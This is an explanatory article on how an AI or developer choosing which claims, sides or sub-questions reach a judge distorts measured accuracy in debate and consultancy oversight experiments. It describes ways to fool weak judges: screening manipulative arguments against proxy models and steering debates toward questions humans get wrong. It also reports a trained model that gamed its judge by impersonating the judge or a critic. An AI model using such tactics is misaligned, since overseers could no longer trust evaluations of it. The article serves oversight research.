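# Selection effects when the arguing party also chooses which claims get evaluated

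## Why the choice of claims changes the measured accuracy of a judge

A selection effect is an error that arises when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. A poll that reaches mostly one party's supporters has this problem, however carefully the pollster counts. Evaluations of AI systems can have it too, because the system under test, or the company behind it, may influence which cases the evaluators examine. Typically, an AI system argues for a claim, a less capable judge decides whether to believe it, and researchers measure how often the judge is right. This measured accuracy depends on the claims as well as the judge, so if the side that argues helps choose the claims, it can rise or fall without any change in the judge.

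Such set-ups come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, illustrate the need with an example from Ajeya Cotra. In it, a language model has learned more medical research than any one clinician, along with much outdated and debunked material. People without medical training want reliable advice from the model but don't know enough to check what it tells them.

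*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to check the first. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system won, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper compares debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good but can let two copies of the program play the game out and count the score. The term "debate" now covers any set-up in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

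In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, to see what the opponent in a debate adds. In its main experiment, people from New York University, most of them competitive debaters, played the role of the AI systems. The judges had not read the science fiction story that the questions were about and saw only the passages that the debaters or consultants chose to quote. They picked the right one of two answers in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. These percentages are judge accuracy, the share of evaluated claims on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. The debater or consultant is the arguing party, a term that also covers a prover in a proof system or a model whose text someone checks.

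Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing the truth, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the overseer doesn't know it. Researchers therefore use tasks whose answers can be checked and withhold knowledge or information from the judge. In the "sandwiching" design that Bowman and colleagues took from Cotra, the model does better than ordinary people on a task but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model, without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. A test set with an answer key can replace the experts. Michael and colleagues asked questions about a story and hid the story from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the reference answers out of their debate training, because anyone who had such answers in a real case would use them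 instead of a judge.

A figure for judge accuracy is therefore an average over some claims with known answers, which researchers offer as evidence about other claims. The claim pool is the full set of claims they want to learn about from the evaluation, and pools differ a great deal. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They then dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly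 unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The difference between the 84% and the 57.6% doesn't show that human judgment declined between 2023 and 2026, because the questions, judges and debaters were all different.

In both experiments the researchers chose all the questions. The judge's measured accuracy changes when the arguing party helps choose them.

### One judge and 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 claims, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The judge reaches the right verdict 95% of the time on the easy claims and 55% of the time on the hard ones, which is little better than chance. On average, it will get 760 easy claims and 110 hard ones right, or 870 in total, so an evaluator who draws claims at random will measure an accuracy of about 87%.

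Suppose the arguing party now chooses which claims the evaluator examines. The evaluator will measure the judge's accuracy as 95% if the chosen claims are all easy, 55% if they are all hard, and 75% if they are an even mix. The judge is the same person or model in every case. A change in the mix is therefore enough to lower the measured accuracy from 95% in one report to 75% in the next, though someone who saw the drop might conclude that the judge had become careless or that the AI system had learned to deceive.

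Evaluating more easy claims does not correct the error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 500 easy claims, the usual 95% interval runs from about 93% to 97%, which excludes the true figure of 87%.

### The covariance formula

Let e(x) be the judge's chance of error on claim x, which is 0.05 for an easy claim and 0.45 for a hard one. Let w(x) be the selection weight, the ratio of how often claim x is evaluated to how often it would be if claims were drawn at random from the pool. A claim with weight 2 is evaluated twice as often as it would be under random drawing, and a claim with weight 0 is never evaluated. The weights average 1 over the pool because choosing some claims more often means choosing others less often.

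The average error on the chosen claims is then the pool average of w times e. Subtracting the ordinary pool average gives

error on chosen claims − error on the pool = mean(w·e) − mean(w)·mean(e) = Cov(w, e).

The derivation only requires that mean(w) equals 1. For the even mix, easy claims make up half of the evaluation and 80% of the pool, so their weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Hard claims have weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The other rows are calculated the same way.

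| Claims evaluated | Weight, easy | Weight, hard | Cov(w, e) | Judge's error | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% | 87% |
| Easy only | 1.25 | 0 | −0.08 | 5% | 95% |
| Even mix | 0.625 | 2.5 | +0.12 | 25% | 75% |
| Hard only | 0 | 5 | +0.32 | 45% | 55% |

Survey statisticians know this identity well. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) writes the gap between a sample average and a population average as the covariance between inclusion in the sample and the quantity of interest, divided by the share of the population sampled. This is algebra, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected. Meng splits the gap into three factors: the correlation between inclusion and the quantity, a term that shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and the spread of the quantity.

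Even a tiny correlation can distort the result. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between a voter's presence in the survey data and support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters have the same average squared error as a random sample of about 400. It takes a larger correlation to distort the result for the 1,000-claim pool because the pool is small. If a party submits 100 easy claims, the correlation between evaluation and error is about −0.17, which raises the judge's measured accuracy by 8 points.

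A random draw works because the weights then don't depend on the judge's errors. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, show that when every member of a population has the same independent chance of inclusion, the covariance is zero on average and only ordinary sampling noise remains. Without a random draw, the evaluator cannot work out the correlation from the chosen claims alone, because that also requires the judge's record on claims that nobody put forward. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about vaccination surveys, which lack information on the people who never answered.

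### Which way the figure moves

The sign of the covariance depends on what the arguing party wants. A developer that wants its system to look well supervised has reason to choose claims that the judge gets right. Claims with low error then get high weights, so the covariance is negative and the measurement overstates the judge's accuracy.

A party that wants false claims accepted does the reverse and looks for claims that the judge gets wrong. An evaluator who measures accuracy on those claims will find a figure below the pool average, which is at least a warning. It is worse if the evaluator measured 87% on a random draw and still relies on that figure while the party chooses what to submit, because the figure is correct for the pool but does not describe the claims that now reach the judge.

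A party that chooses which of its claims get evaluated gains when the judge accepts a false claim, but not when the judge rejects a true one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings on coding and logic problems. In those three, the critic cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the rate at which the judge rejected right ones. The paper avoided plain accuracy as its main measure because the proportion of right answers varied between settings, and a judge that approves everything scores well wherever most answers are right.

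If the judge's errors were spread evenly, with the same e(x) for every claim, the covariance would be zero whatever the weights, and the arguing party's choice of claims would not affect the measured accuracy. Whether errors cluster in places that an arguing party can find is an empirical question. Training runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that they do. The team trained one Gemini model to write solutions that a weaker, frozen Gemini judge would accept. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate while the trained model's reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text in which the model posed as the judge or as a critic.

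The problems came from a fixed set, so the trained model could not choose its questions. It did choose the answers and the wording around them, so part of the decline is due to persuasion rather than selection. The two effects are hard to separate when a claim always comes with an argument. Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge's performance stable for much longer.

### How far it can move

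An evaluator who knows only the judge's average error over a pool of claims can still bound how far selection can raise it. Suppose the average error is ε and the party can restrict the evaluation to a fraction s of the pool. The selected claims cannot contain more expected errors than the whole pool, so their average error is at most ε/s (and never more than 100%). For example, if the average error is 5%, a pool of 1,000 claims contains 50 expected errors. If s is 10%, the party selects 100 claims, and if all 50 errors are among them, the judge's error rate on those claims is 50%.

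The same reasoning appears in work on how well prediction models perform for minorities. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows that a model's worst performance on any subgroup making up at least a given share of the population is its average performance over the worst tail of that size. An evaluator who knows the overall average but nothing about the tail is left with the ε/s bound.

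The bound limits how high the error can go, but the actual worst case may be lower. In the pool of 800 easy and 200 hard claims, the average error is 13%, so the bound allows an error of up to 65% when only a fifth of the pool is evaluated. The actual worst case is 45%, which occurs when only the hard claims are evaluated, because 40 of the 130 expected errors are among the easy claims. But an evaluator rarely knows how the errors are distributed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this a weakness of debate because, even if humans answer only a small fraction of ordinary questions wrongly, nobody knows which fraction, and trained debaters could end up steering most questions into it. A soundness guarantee avoids this problem by capping the chance of acceptance for each false claim separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and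 Sedoc, 2026) also contrasts this kind of guarantee with average error.

The arguing party can search for the judge's errors without knowing in advance where they are. Suppose 2% of claims fool the judge, so that a random audit would measure 98% accuracy. A party that draws 50 claims at random has a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of finding at least one that fools the judge. With 149 draws, the probability passes 95%. If the party then submits only a claim that fools the judge, the judge's 98% accuracy on random claims offers very little protection.

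To find claims that fool the judge, the party needs access to the judge or a decent substitute, and substitutes are easy to find. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side in a manipulative style, such as by adding heavy jargon or logical fallacies. They tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. When 369 people then judged the debates, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

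Because of the screening, the 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of jargon or verbosity in an average debate. It is a fair estimate for opponents who screen their arguments first, and those opponents are the main concern.

### What the arguing party may choose

The most obvious choice is which questions to ask. A model that writes its own test items, or a developer that picks the problems for a demonstration, sets the weights before any argument begins. The easy-only evaluation in the 1,000-claim example results from this kind of choice.

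The party may also choose the sub-question while the main question stays fixed. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after 20 rounds a range of about a million numbers has shrunk to a single number, which the judge can test. Bob's choices help the judge because he has every reason to expose the lie and the judge can check the final number without error. If a human judge were unreliable on certain topics, a debater with a false case would have reason to steer the debate toward those topics.

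Choosing which results to show can raise measured accuracy the most, because the developer can leave out verdicts known to be wrong, not just claims on which the judge is likely to err. A developer could run the judge on all 1,000 claims, publish 100 verdicts that turned out right and report an accuracy of 100%, even if the judge was right on only 200 claims. Choosing the claims beforehand could not have raised the expected accuracy above 95%, since the judge sometimes errs even on easy claims.

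Finally, the party may choose which side to argue. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, half of the consultants had to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 50%. If the consultant can pick its answer, the same judge scores whatever the consultant would score alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so a person who always accepted the model's own answer would score 75%. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe an extreme case they call OpenTrust, a protocol without oversight in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. As long as the AI is mostly truthful, OpenTrust beats every protocol that relies on a weak judge's own verdict.

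## Debate experiments in which the AI picks the answer it defends

In most debate experiments, researchers take questions with known answers, reduce the options to one right and one wrong answer, and tell the AI which to defend. In consultancy, it must defend the wrong one half the time. Other experiments let the AI defend whichever answer it thinks is right. The judge's accuracy then depends heavily on how often the AI is right, and this can reverse the result of a comparison between debate and consultancy.

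### Where the questions and the sides come from

The questions mostly come from existing datasets, often QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. Each question has four answers but a debate needs two, so Michael and colleagues kept the right answer and the wrong one that QuALITY's checkers had most often marked as the best distractor. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, usually paired the right answer with a random wrong one. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, they made some. For school arithmetic, they had a Gemini model write 32 short programs per problem and used one that gave the wrong result. They also drew on TruthfulQA, whose makers picked questions likely to draw false answers from language models, and this filtering has its own effects.

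In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) needed claims on which people already disagreed, so they took fact-checked statements about COVID-19. They had GPT-4o screen the statements on criteria such as whether the false version was plausible, and then picked 121 by hand.

These decisions affect how hard the judge's task is. For example, a random wrong answer is probably easier to reject than the best distractor. But the researchers make these decisions before the argument starts, and the arguing AI doesn't influence them.

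Michael and colleagues assigned sides in consultancy for two reasons. First, they wanted a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches the model to sound truthful, and a consultant assigned to defend a false answer shows how much damage that could do. Second, they wanted a fair comparison with debate, where the judge always sees one right and one wrong answer and starts from even odds. If consultants were usually right, the judge would have reason to believe them before reading their arguments.

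Recchia and colleagues point out that assigning the AI a side also gives the experiment equal statistical power to study cases where the AI argues for the right answer and cases where it argues for the wrong one.

### What free choice does to the judge's accuracy

Let p be the share of questions on which the AI defends the right answer. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's verdict is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so

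accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so that a = b = 0.8. With assigned sides, p is 0.5 and the judge's accuracy is 0.40 + 0.10 = 50%, which is chance. If the AI chooses its side and picks the right answer 90% of the time, the same judge scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The extra 24 points come entirely from the AI's choice of side, since the judge still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In the covariance formula, that choice gives right answers a weight of 1.8 and wrong answers a weight of 0.2.

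The formula is equivalent to (1 − b) + p(a + b − 1), so accuracy rises with p when a + b is more than 1, that is, when the judge accepts more than half of an even mix of right and wrong answers. When p is 0.5, accuracy equals ½ + (a − b)/2, so it depends only on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones.

| Judge | a | b | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
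| Accepts 80% of everything | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 65% | 74% |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Accepts 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| People judging COVID-19 claims | 0.84 | 0.63 | 61% | 72% | 79% |

At p = 0.9, the judge who accepts every answer scores higher than the only judge in the table who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

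The last row uses real verdicts from 448 consultancy sessions in which Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for an assigned position. Pooling their results, judges accepted the position in 84% of sessions where it was correct (a = 0.84) and 63% where it was wrong (b = 0.63). Their overall accuracy was 60.0%, against 70.1% for debate. If the consultant had been right nine times out of ten and a and b had stayed the same, accuracy under consultancy would have been 79%. Debate would have stayed at 70.1%, because the judge sees a case for both answers whichever one the AI prefers. Consultancy would overtake debate once p passed about 0.70.

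That calculation assumes b stays the same when the AI chooses, which is doubtful. When the consultant was wrong, judges ended up on its side 81% of the time if they had already believed the false position, and 51% of the time if they had not. A consultant that could choose which false positions to defend would do best to pick the ones the judge already believed.

### Assigned and open roles in 2024

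Kenton and colleagues compared the assigned and free-choice designs in 2024. Their models are long out of date, but the comparison is useful because both designs used the same recorded arguments.

The experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks in which the judge could not see the article. Five tasks on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge had no hidden text, and one task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The team ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer.

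When debaters were assigned sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. Compared with answering alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge on the reading tasks, where debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. On the text tasks without an article, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

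The free-choice versions are called open consultancy and open debate, and the team built them without generating any new arguments. It first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. For open consultancy, it kept only the consultancies in which the model had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of questions in the reading tasks, 84% in the other text tasks and 71% in the image task. For open debate, the team labelled the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist. Every debate has such a debater, so the team kept them all.

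The open consultancy results are a subset of the assigned consultancy results, with the same judges and verdicts. Any difference in accuracy between the two comes from which verdicts the team counted.

The difference was large enough to change the ranking of debate and consultancy. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Someone who saw only the open results would conclude that adding an opposing debater either doesn't help judges or makes them less accurate.

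In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judge accepted the protagonist's right answers slightly less often than in consultancy, and its wrong answers much less often. But on the reading tasks the AI picked the right answer about 88% of the time, so a small loss of accuracy on the right picks could outweigh a large gain on the wrong ones. For example, if debate lowered the judge's accuracy by 5 points on the right picks and raised it by 30 points on the wrong ones, overall accuracy would fall by almost a point.

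The AI's wrong picks matter more if the judge's verdicts are used to train it. A judge who finds right and wrong answers equally convincing rewards both, so training reinforces the mistakes the AI already makes.

The 2024 results also show that b depends on who chooses. When consultants defended wrong answers, judges did worse in the open version than in the assigned one. The paper's hypothesis is that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, whereas assigned sides are unrelated to difficulty. The open debates fit this explanation, since the judge again did better when the protagonist was right than when it was wrong. The judge could not have been reacting to the "protagonist" label, because the team added it afterwards. The difference must come from the questions, or from the model arguing better for answers it believes.

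Free choice also leaves few wrong answers to study. In a reading task with 128 questions, an AI that picks the wrong answer 12% of the time defends about 15 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy on them can extend 25 percentage points in either direction. Assigned consultancy has 128 wrong answers for the same task.

### Measuring what the AI gains from telling the truth

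Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the AI's incentive to be honest instead of the judge's accuracy. They run each question twice, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. Let t be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the case for it, and f the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the case for that. The agent score difference is

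log t − log f.

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. (The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.) The difference is zero for a judge who gives a probability of 0.8 to whatever it hears, and also for OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge always believes the AI. The team found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose, argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge in OpenTrust would have been right on over 90% of them.

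In a small experiment on 100 such problems, GPT-4o-mini judged arguments by stronger models. The reported figures use a different scoring rule, which avoids infinite values. A score of zero means that lying works as well as honesty, and the maximum is 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge answering without help scored 1.24.

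The measure removes the effect of the AI's preferred side, because p does not appear in it. Assigning sides does much the same for judges who only say yes or no, since accuracy at p = 0.5 depends only on a − b. The main advantage of the new measure is that it also works for protocols where accuracy is a poor measure of incentives, such as one where the judge never hears the AI.

The choice of questions still affects the result, because the score is an average over the researchers' questions, and it can hide the ones on which lying scores higher. Suppose that t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 on 90 of 100 questions, and that t is 0.6 and f is 0.9 on the other ten. The average difference between ln t and ln f is about 0.95, which looks like a strong incentive to be honest, but an AI that picks the answer more likely to win will still lie on those ten questions. The paper suggests that future work should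 look at the worst scores as well as the average.

The measure also relies on role-play, because its figure for lying comes from a model that was told to lie. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skilfully.

### Judges who defer when they do not know

Judges who work with an AI are sometimes more accurate than the AI alone, but this does not prove that they can evaluate its arguments. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on the factual questions, people who went beyond one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly. A replication showed the same pattern.

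They suggest that some of the gain came from a simple strategy in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions, and is equally accurate on those a person knows and those they don't. A person who knows 20% of the answers for certain and defers on the rest will get 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80% right, five points better than the model, without assessing any arguments. This gain comes from knowledge the person already had, and it disappears once the model also gets those questions right.

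The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern whatever strategy they used. The explanation also doesn't cover the reading questions in the 2022 study, where people working with the model again did better than the model alone.

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues wrote or adapted questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI gave its own answers. The researchers had fixed p at 75%, so they could not mistake a change in the AI's accuracy for a change in the judges.

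In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions. They got about 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly worse than the model's own 75%. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% against 69%), but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. The open debates of 2024 had shown a similar pattern with AI judges.

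The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and around 20 minutes of online research per question. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also received AI-written research tips were right 73% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even where it was wrong. Ten other people who worked without AI also scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

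### Who picks the answers in the 2026 experiments

The 2026 papers differ on whether to let the AI choose its answer. Elasky and colleagues give it the most freedom. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, so the researchers don't supply a list of answers. A second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. Both models can therefore end up on the same side, which the 2024 paper had left for future work. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The models used as proposers were right between 60% and 74% of the time when they just answered the problems.

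The paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right solutions and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. For the judge who accepts 80% of solutions, right or wrong, macro-F1 rises only from about 45% at p = 0.5 to 49% at p = 0.9, while accuracy rises from 50% to 74%. Macro-F1 therefore removes most of the effect of p in this example.

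In the three pairings where the critic helped, it raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. In one pairing, they checked the solution themselves in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the solver also chooses its own answer, while training rewards the critic for opposing it. The team tracks the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are correct, a the judge's chance of accepting a correct answer, and b its chance of accepting a wrong one. If a = b, the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and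 the coefficient stays at zero even when the AI improves. Otherwise, the coefficient can change with p even when a and b stay fixed. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, it falls from 0.60 at p = 0.5 to 0.41 at p = 0.9.

This is unlikely to explain the decline the team observed without a critic. A rise in the solver's accuracy from two thirds to three quarters, roughly the improvement in these runs, would lower the coefficient for such a judge by only about 0.03. Later in training, the coefficient kept falling even as the solver's accuracy fell, so the judge's verdicts really were getting worse.

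The paper's main accuracy figures measure how often the solver's answers were right. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate training, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

The training runs also show that p can change with the incentives. In one experiment, the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than that of solvers without the instruction, but during training it stopped following the instruction and reached a similar peak. The team hypothesizes that solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. If the judge were easier to fool than to convince, the same training could move p in the opposite direction.

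Carro and colleagues still assigned the sides, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both answers. They tested human and AI judges on the same pairs of statements. In some runs, the AI judge had no special instructions. In others, the researchers told it to hold a general belief about the topic. This belief was true half the time and false the other half.

| AI judge | No instructed belief: before → after debate | Instructed belief: before → after debate |
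|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an instructed belief, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48% without an instructed belief. The researchers assigned the sides, so none of these scores is higher because Opus 4.5 preferred true answers. The scores do depend on whether the researchers gave the judges an instructed belief, which lowered the judges' starting accuracy by more than 30 points on the same claims.

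### The case for each design

Assigning the AI a side tests the judge harder than letting it choose. The AI has to argue for wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike, so the judge cannot score well just by trusting it. The result also does not depend on the AI being mostly truthful, as today's models are. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy, in which the AI picks its answer, because future systems may choose differently.

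The drawback is that assigned consultancy is easy to beat. The same paper observes that debate's advantage over it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Assigning sides may also overstate the judge's ability, because models trained to be honest can be poor liars. The 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues acknowledges that such training may have held back its dishonest debaters.

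Free choice is closer to real use than instructing the AI to defend the wrong answer half the time, because deployed assistants are usually right and their users generally know it. An experiment on misplaced trust needs to reproduce those conditions. With free choice, the AI's errors also fall on the questions it finds difficult, as they would in real use, and consultancy is not handicapped by arguments that the AI would never have made. But high accuracy in such an experiment may reflect the AI's ability more than the judge's. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term open consultancy in 2024, wanted the consultant to be trained to convince the judge, which would make it a stronger opponent. Recchia and colleagues did not do this, nor did DeepMind in its 2024 experiments.

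Researchers can combine most of the benefits of both designs in one experiment, because the 2024 method needs no additional arguments. They can have the AI argue for each answer to every question, record which answer it would have picked, and report a and b separately for the answers it would have picked and those it would have rejected. Readers can then calculate the judge's accuracy for any p. The most important of these figures for oversight is b on the AI's own wrong picks, and estimating it well requires many more wrong picks than the 15 or so that a typical reading task provided in 2024.

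## Debates in which the arguing AIs steer which sub-question reaches the human

In the experiments described so far, the judge heard arguments about the whole question. Some questions are too large for that, such as whether a program with a million lines of code is safe to run. A recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, breaks such questions down. Alice supports her answer with several smaller claims, Bob picks one that he says is false, and they repeat this until a human can judge the claim in dispute. Whoever the human sides with on that claim wins the debate.

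If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million possible final questions, and the human answers one of them. Alice influences which one by how she splits her claims, and Bob by which branch he attacks. The human's accuracy on a question drawn at random from the million is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on the one they are given.

Suppose Alice is honest and her argument rests on 1,000 small claims, all of them true. The human judges 99% of such claims correctly, so on average they would wrongly reject ten of the 1,000. Bob can defeat Alice's true answer if he finds just one claim that the human would wrongly reject. If the human's errors are independent, the chance that at least one such claim exists is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. A dishonest Alice can exploit the opposite error by resting her case on a false claim that the human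 will accept. She then wins even if Bob points to that claim.

Most theoretical work on recursive debate addresses a different problem, how to get the flawed claim to the human at all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use little computation to build an argument whose flaw an honest opponent could find only by solving an intractable problem. Under certain stability assumptions, the paper's protocol lets the honest side win with about as much computation as the dishonest side uses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with a protocol in which Bob can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim for any incorrect claim, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

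That paper also shows that training debaters to win makes them honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Whether those exceptions matter depends on how debate is used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the assumptions debate would need, relies on a low-stakes setting where a few mistakes are acceptable.

Neither kind of progress helps if the flawed claim reaches the human, who then misjudges it. As Zhang and colleagues observe, earlier formal work on debate treats human judgments as correct by definition, so it can't account for human mistakes. Accounting for debaters who steer towards those mistakes therefore requires an assumption about how common they are.

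### Letting one debater overrule the human

Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 debate proposal, suggested such an assumption in a 2025 post for UK AISI. He starts from an ideal procedure that would reach a safe answer by asking a human a huge number of small questions. Nobody could run it in full, and debate is a way to skip most of the steps. If the human's errors were random noise, the procedure could cancel them by asking often enough. Repetition does not cancel systematic errors, so the procedure would have to avoid the questions they affect and reach its answer through others. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible causes of such errors.

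Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of any procedure. He assumes instead that the human is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. (Developers can deal with known errors separately.) He then adds a rule that lets Bob choose a set of questions, covering at most a share ε of μ, on which he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

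An honest Bob can fill this set with the questions that the human gets wrong. If Alice steers the debate to one of them, he overrules the human's answer, and her false claim fails. But a dishonest Bob can overrule correct answers in the same way. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any ε-share of questions. Irving is less sure what happens with limited debaters, because the rule then protects only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

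If the pool has 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of 20 steps, Bob can break it by overruling one. If she has 100 separate arguments, each sufficient alone and with no questions in common, he can break one link in each, so she needs 101. The rule protects the judge from false claims, but true claims with too little independent support will also lose.

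### Which distribution the error limit refers to

Irving points out that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies the question distribution μ, and he considers two candidates. One is the natural distribution, which could be the questions that people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. He expects the two to be very different. By the ε/s bound, a human who errs on at most 1% of natural questions could still be wrong every time if the debaters concentrate on 1% of them.

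Developers can always measure the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the final questions, but they may not know the natural distribution. They can also audit the judge directly by having a better-informed panel answer a random sample of the recorded questions and counting its disagreements with the ordinary judge. The audit applies only to the debaters who produced those questions, and further training could lead them to questions in the pool that the judge answers less accurately. Irving stresses that the limit on human error remains an assumption for either distribution.

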